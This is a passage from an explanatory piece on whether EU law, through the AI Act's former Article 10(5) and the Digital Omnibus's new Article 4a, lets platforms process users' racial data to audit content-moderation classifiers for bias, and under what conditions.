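Explicit consent could cover a voluntary survey, but not estimates about people who never agreed to them. The original Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, let providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias. Platforms couldn't rely on that permission to audit their moderation classifiers, because the Act's high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary content moderation.

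The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026 by replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to companies that provide or use "other AI systems and models". The regulation doesn't mention moderation, and its example is software that assesses applications for public permits. But a moderation classifier is an AI system, and biased removals can interfere with freedom of expression and the right to non-discrimination. Moderation therefore appears to fall within the permission, though the provision is too new for this reading to be settled.

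The permission applies only when using the data is strictly necessary. The EU's data protection bodies asked for that limit in January 2026, according to National Law Review. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that lawmakers reinstated it in the final agreement.

A platform must also meet six conditions. One is that it can't detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Matched texts written for a test are synthetic data, so a platform would have to explain why they aren't enough. It could reasonably answer that they miss cases where posts are penalised for their topic, and can't show how many people lost posts. The platform must also protect the data on users' race with measures such as pseudonyms and strict access controls, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends,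 whichever comes first.

Meta's survey is hardest to reconcile with the condition that no other party may receive or access the data. A platform could argue that a university receiving a meaningless fragment doesn't have access to anyone's race, but YouGov receives readable answers. Explicit consent under the GDPR may be a safer basis for such a survey. LinkedIn's internal design fits the condition better, but it depends on US census tables of race by surname and area. France, as Bogen notes, rejects official racial categories on principle, so a platform there would struggle to find comparable figures.

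Article 4a covers only the detection and correction of bias. It would not let a platform look up an author's race to decide whether to remove a post, and it doesn't clearly cover an audit of human moderators. The GDPR may also change. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that Parliament was still working on a separate proposal to amend data protection law when negotiators agreed on the AI amendments in May 2026.

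Article 4a also does not require anyone to look for bias in a moderation system. The largest platforms face pressure to do so mainly because the Digital Services Act requires them to assess risks to fundamental rights.
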